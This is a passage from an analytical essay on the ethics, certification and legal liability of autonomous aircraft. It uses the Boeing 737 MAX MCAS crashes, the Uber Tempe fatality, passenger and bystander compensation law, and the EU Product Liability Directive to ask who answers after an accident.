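Hernandez and Cleland-Huang also found a conflict in one scenario, where the ethical advice was to turn the cameras off for privacy and the regulatory advice was to keep recording for traceability. They regard such conflicts as useful because the operator sees both considerations. That is reasonable when there is time to think, but an operator whose aircraft has five minutes of battery left may not want to read three competing paragraphs of advice. The final evaluation used only three scenarios and no human operators, so it does not show whether the advice improves decisions.

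### Preferences that change during operation

RAVEN updates its advice as the situation changes, but its reference texts stay the same. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that the values themselves may have to change while a system is in use. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance the quality of its data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby. People may want more privacy near homes than in a nature reserve, and animals may need more distance in some seasons than in others.

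Autili and colleagues keep safety and airspace law fixed and let preferences vary only within those limits. Designers would specify how the drone collects preferences, detects conflicts and updates its behaviour, but not the preferences themselves. Software would negotiate between the operator, residents, conservation agencies and others, and record why it changed a route.

This could suit decisions about noise or filming, where people have time to respond, but not a forced landing, when nobody can consult the neighbours. It also does not help in cases where breaking a rule is right, because the law stays fixed.

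Changing preferences also complicate approval. An authority would have to certify limits that no update may cross, rather than a single ranking, and a proof could help establish that updates stay within those limits. Residents who complain often might push flights over a district where fewer people have time to complain. Autili and colleagues include manipulation and the representation of people who do not take part among their open questions, and they offer a research agenda rather than a working system.

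### The case for legal compliance alone

Supporters of legal compliance can accept that laws are sometimes wrong and still want aircraft to follow only the law. Their best argument is that everyone can read it. A resident can look up how low a drone may fly, and another pilot can predict what the drone will do, without access to the manufacturer's software.

People can also contest the law, sometimes successfully. The FAA gave small-drone pilots their emergency power because critics found situations in which the draft rule would have been dangerous. When it reopened comments on the right-of-way proposal, pilots had another chance to object to the case in which the lawful action would be wrong. People have no such chance to contest a private ranking of harms, because those it affects may not know it exists.

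The law also applies equally to everyone. An airline can't buy a version that gives more weight to its own passengers, and a company that disagrees with a rule has to persuade the regulator before its aircraft may act differently. This protects people from a designer's mistaken moral views as well as selfish ones.

If aircraft must always follow the rules, some will obey a bad rule and cause harm before anyone changes it. Supporters of strict compliance can reduce that harm by putting emergency exceptions for software into the regulations, just as Germany put its rule on personal features into regulation. An aircraft that climbs above 400 feet to avoid a helicopter would then be acting lawfully under a published exception, and a court could check whether the exception's conditions were met.

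## Whether anyone answers after an accident

A court can check whether an aircraft met the conditions of a published exception only if somebody brings a case. Existing law usually gets victims paid after an accident, but it is much less reliable at making anyone explain a decision or change it. People who want authorities to certify only safety are therefore partly right if they argue that the law already deals with accidents. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best test of that argument, since investigators, prosecutors, juries and legislators have all spent years on them.

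### A function that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), describes how the original version worked:

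1. **Trigger.** The pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor reports that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle.
2. **Action.** MCAS moves the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.
3. **Override.** The pilots can stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. **Repeat.** If the sensor still reads too high five seconds after the pilots use those switches, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

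The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and 189 people died. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing another 157 people.

The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, identified the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention this, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

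### How Boeing classified the hazard

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and classified this as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. It chose that class because it assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow a memorised procedure.

Boeing's simulator tests made its assumption about how pilots would respond look safer than it was. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that triggered the movement. In the real flights, that reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews of the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight all responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

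Boeing also had a warning from one of its own test pilots. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot responds to this condition within four seconds, but the test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had no legal duty to report this to the FAA, as the House committee's Democratic staff acknowledge in an otherwise scathing report.

The classification mattered a great deal. If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 1.2 million hours in total. At that rate, the limit for a major condition, one in 100,000 hours, allows 12 such events a year, while the limit for a catastrophic condition allows one in about 830 years. The rule against single failures would also have prohibited a design in which one bad sensor could bring down the aircraft.

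The FAA lets manufacturers appoint staff to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules, so Boeing employees did some of the checking. One of them raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation and false sensor data, both of which later proved fatal, but did not pass the concerns on to the FAA. Both Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee staff concluded that the regulations must therefore be flawed.

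The case is strong evidence that an approval can rest on a false assumption about people, but poor evidence about machine judgement, because MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not weigh one harm against another. Approval of an aircraft with no crew would still depend on assumptions about people. An applicant might assume that a supervisor on the ground will read an alert within ten seconds, or that people in a field will hear the aircraft and move. Somebody has to test those assumptions with all the distractions people would face in practice.

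### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The department did not charge the company with causing the deaths or designing an unsafe aircraft.

The case then took more than five years to end without a conviction:

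- **January 2021.** Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case.
- **May 2024.** Prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme for preventing fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.
- **July to December 2024.** Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.
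- **May to November 2025.** The department agreed not to prosecute, and O'Connor dismissed the charge. He held that he had no power to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) quotes him.
- **March to May 2026.** The appeals court refused to revive the case, and then refused to rehear it, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

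Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families actively supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026). Other families had fought both agreements and never got a ruling on whether a court could set the first one aside. The appeals court found their challenge premature in 2023, and by 2026 it was too late because Boeing's breach had ended the first agreement.

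The two agreements did produce a lot of money. The 2021 figures come from The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each*, and the 2025 figures from Newsmax:

| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Airlines that bought the aircraft | $1.77 billion | None |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality work | None | $455 million |

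About 70% of the 2021 total went to airlines. The two family funds together come to $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, or about $2.73 million for each person killed.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person to stand trial. He faced fraud charges over what he had told the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had expanded the function. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal left no individual criminally responsible, though it does not establish that his lawyers' account was right.

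### Juries that decided only the amount

Boeing settled most of the families' civil claims on confidential terms. It had admitted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, so the trials that took place concerned only the amount of compensation. In May 2026 a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24, as KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026) reports. The award included $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for grief. The court had dismissed the family's claims for punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers, and the family planned to appeal.

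Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on the same flight, wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable and did not want to accept money from the company directly, her lawyer said. In August a jury awarded the family $29 million, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Connolly Ryan heard Boeing accept full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time, more than seven years after the crash. That admission clearly had value to her, but because Boeing made it, no jury had to examine why the company had relied on one sensor.

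Most of the public explanation came from the House committee and accident investigators rather than the courts. The committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews, while the investigators reconstructed the flights. The correction also came from outside the courts. Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.

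Congress also passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large transport aeroplanes must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the Act makes it harder for managers to pressure them. The Act also directed the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond. The disclosure duty would be useful for autonomous aircraft, but its limit to large transport aeroplanes means it would not apply to most air taxis or delivery drones.

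### A safety driver convicted in Arizona

The law did punish an individual after a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross its path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving.

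Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

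This is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes, except that the conviction was not simply misplaced blame, because Vasquez could have braked in time by paying attention. But the conviction held nobody responsible for the decision to release software that did not account for people crossing in the middle of a road. If the car had had no safety driver, prosecutors might have charged nobody.

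### A passenger's claim

The law on compensation is much clearer than the criminal law. For a passenger hurt on an international flight in a pilotless air taxi, the main rules are in the Montreal Convention of 1999, and a claim would go roughly as follows:

1. **Accident.** The passenger must show that an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving, caused the injury. US courts define an accident as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger.
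2. **Automatic liability.** The airline must pay proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights, an international unit of account. That is roughly $200,000. It cannot avoid this by showing that it was careful.
3. **Liability above the limit.** The airline must also pay the rest unless it proves that neither it nor its "servants or agents" were negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame.
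4. **Other defendants.** The passenger can also sue the manufacturer, and an airline that has paid can try to recover the money from it.

A crash landing in a car park would plainly count as an accident, but the definition still causes disputes. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to clarify it in the case of a teenager who died of cardiac arrest on a flight (Chiem, 2026, *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit*).

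Autonomy could make a difference at the third step. When a pilot carelessly chooses a bad landing site, the airline is liable for its employee's negligence. Software is not an employee, and a court might find that everyone at the airline had acted reasonably in buying and maintaining it. If the passenger's losses were 1 million special drawing rights, the airline would then owe 151,880, and the passenger would have to seek the other 848,120 from the manufacturer. The responsibility gap that Matthias describes could therefore appear in compensation law, but only for losses above the limit.

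The Convention does not cover purely domestic flights, which most air taxi flights will be. The EU applies the same rules to domestic flights by its own airlines. In the United States, a domestic passenger generally relies on state law and has to prove negligence or a defective product.

### A claim by someone on the ground

Bystanders have no contract with the airline, and their legal rights depend on the country. A 1952 international convention makes the operator liable for damage on the ground, but many countries, including the United States, never joined it.

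In the United Kingdom, an aircraft's owner is generally liable for damage it causes on the ground, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. Germany has a similar rule for whoever keeps the aircraft, but limits liability according to the aircraft's weight. Most US states require proof of negligence, although a few have kept stricter liability rules.

Proving negligence could be difficult after an autonomous landing. The family of a child hurt in the car park beside the school might have to show what a reasonable operator would have known about how the software ranked landing sites. In Britain or Germany, where liability is strict, they would only have to show that the aircraft hit the child. Strict liability is much better for victims who need money quickly, but it means that nobody has to find out in court why the aircraft landed in the car park.

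### Claims against the manufacturer

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

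Several of the directive's provisions would help with autonomous aircraft. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers stay liable for defects that come from updates under their control or from software that keeps learning.

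A manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Manufacturers may be tempted to use it when a neural network fails in a way that surprised its designers. The defence should be hard to sustain if a known search method would have found the failure.

It is less clear when a ranking of landing sites counts as a defect. People are surely entitled to expect an aircraft to land on an empty road rather than in a car park beside a full school. It is harder to say what they can expect when the choice is between a small risk to a crowd and a large risk to two passengers. If the aircraft protected the crowd and both passengers died, the passengers' families could call its ranking defective, and if it had the opposite ranking and hit the crowd, the bystanders' families could do the same.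 Courts could end up setting ethical policy case by case, and differently in each country.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made it easier for people suing over somebody's fault, such as an operator's careless use of AI, to obtain evidence and to link the fault to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive provides much of the same help for claims against manufacturers, but claims that an operator was at fault still depend on national law.

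Operators get little from the new directive because only natural persons can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. A drone company that loses aircraft to a software fault has to rely on its contract and general law. Airlines that bought the MAX have had mixed results. They shared the $1.77 billion from the 2021 agreement, but in May 2026 a jury sided with Boeing in a dispute over lost income, according to RTHK's *Jury throws in lot with Boeing on lost 737 Max income* (2026). Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are still suing, alleging that Boeing overstated the aircraft's safety, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

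### When paying is cheaper than changing

Compensation can work as intended while a bad ranking of landing sites stays in use. Suppose a fleet's software causes one harmful landing every two years, and each costs the manufacturer's insurer $5 million. Rewriting the ranking, repeating the proofs and tests and getting the new version approved would cost $20 million. A company that considered only compensation would need eight years of avoided claims, at $2.5 million a year, to recover that cost. It might prefer to settle each claim confidentially, so that the next family would not learn that the same ranking had already led to a harmful landing.

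Defenders of liability law can reply that payments encourage safer designs without anyone having to prove fault. Insurers raise premiums, customers leave, and the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen. But that incentive was strong because two airliners crashed within five months and killed everyone on board. A drone fleet that injures one person every two years would face no comparable incentive.

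Lawsuits can also produce explanations if they get far enough. Families of 53 of the 179 people killed in the Jeju Air crash of December 2024 are suing Boeing in the United States, partly because US courts can force the company to hand over records. The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026) reports that the families want to know how the aircraft's systems responded after a bird strike, while investigations in Korea have concentrated on an embankment at the airport. The families expected Boeing to try to move the case to Korea. A settlement could end the case before any records became public.

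### How far a certificate protects the manufacturer

A type certificate can help a manufacturer in court but does not give it immunity. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a pilot's widow sued over an engine whose design the FAA had approved. A US appeals court ruled that this approval did not by itself displace state law on defective products. A manufacturer can still argue that federal rules made it impossible to use a safer design. Juries can generally treat compliance with federal rules as evidence that a design was reasonable, and in an ordinary case they may find it persuasive.

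Congress could let certificates protect manufacturers from some state-law claims, as it did for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the most rigorous form of federal device approval blocks many such claims. If makers of autonomous aircraft had similar protection, the quality of the approval would matter far more, because victims would have fewer chances to challenge a bad approval after an accident.

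The approval authority is very hard to sue in the United States. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government was immune from claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying aircraft, because deciding how thoroughly to check a manufacturer's work is a matter of policy. Many respondents to EASA's survey wanted to hold the approval authority accountable, but in the United States it would answer mainly to legislators.

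Adding ethics to certification could protect manufacturers from some claims. The EU directive excuses a manufacturer if complying with legal requirements made its product defective. A certificate that only accepts a company's own ranking of harms should not provide this defence, since the company could have chosen another ranking. But if the law dictated the ranking, a manufacturer that followed it might have a complete defence. Legislators or regulators, whom voters can hold to account, would then make the decision, but an injured family might lose its claim against the manufacturer. A law that prescribes a ranking should therefore specify who must compensate people harmed when an aircraft follows it.

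### Investigation without blame

Aviation keeps accident investigation separate from decisions about blame and liability. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for these investigations, their sole purpose is to prevent accidents. In the United States, courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on an accident as evidence in a claim for damages, though they can use the investigators' factual findings.

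Supporters of this tradition argue that people talk more freely when their answers are less likely to be used against them. The tradition is also fast. Six months after the second MAX crash, the NTSB issued seven recommendations, including that Boeing reassess its assumptions about pilots with every relevant alert included, and that the same be done for other manufacturers' large aircraft. The first jury verdict came more than six years after those recommendations.

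The method suits autonomous aircraft in one respect. When software makes a bad choice, every aircraft with that version may repeat it, so finding the cause quickly matters more than finding someone to blame. Career worries can't affect what a flight recorder records, but investigators will also need the engineers who wrote the software to answer candidly, and those engineers have careers to protect.

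However, investigators can only recommend changes, and the authority or the company may decline to make them. An accident could also happen without any malfunction. If an aircraft followed its approved ranking and killed two passengers to avoid hitting a crowd, investigators could establish what it detected and which landing sites it rejected. They could recommend a different ranking, but they have no special authority to decide whose risk should come first.

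Families who want a finding of fault have to seek it in court, where they may need to prove again much of what the investigators already know. If the company settles or admits liability, as Boeing did, the court may never rule on fault.
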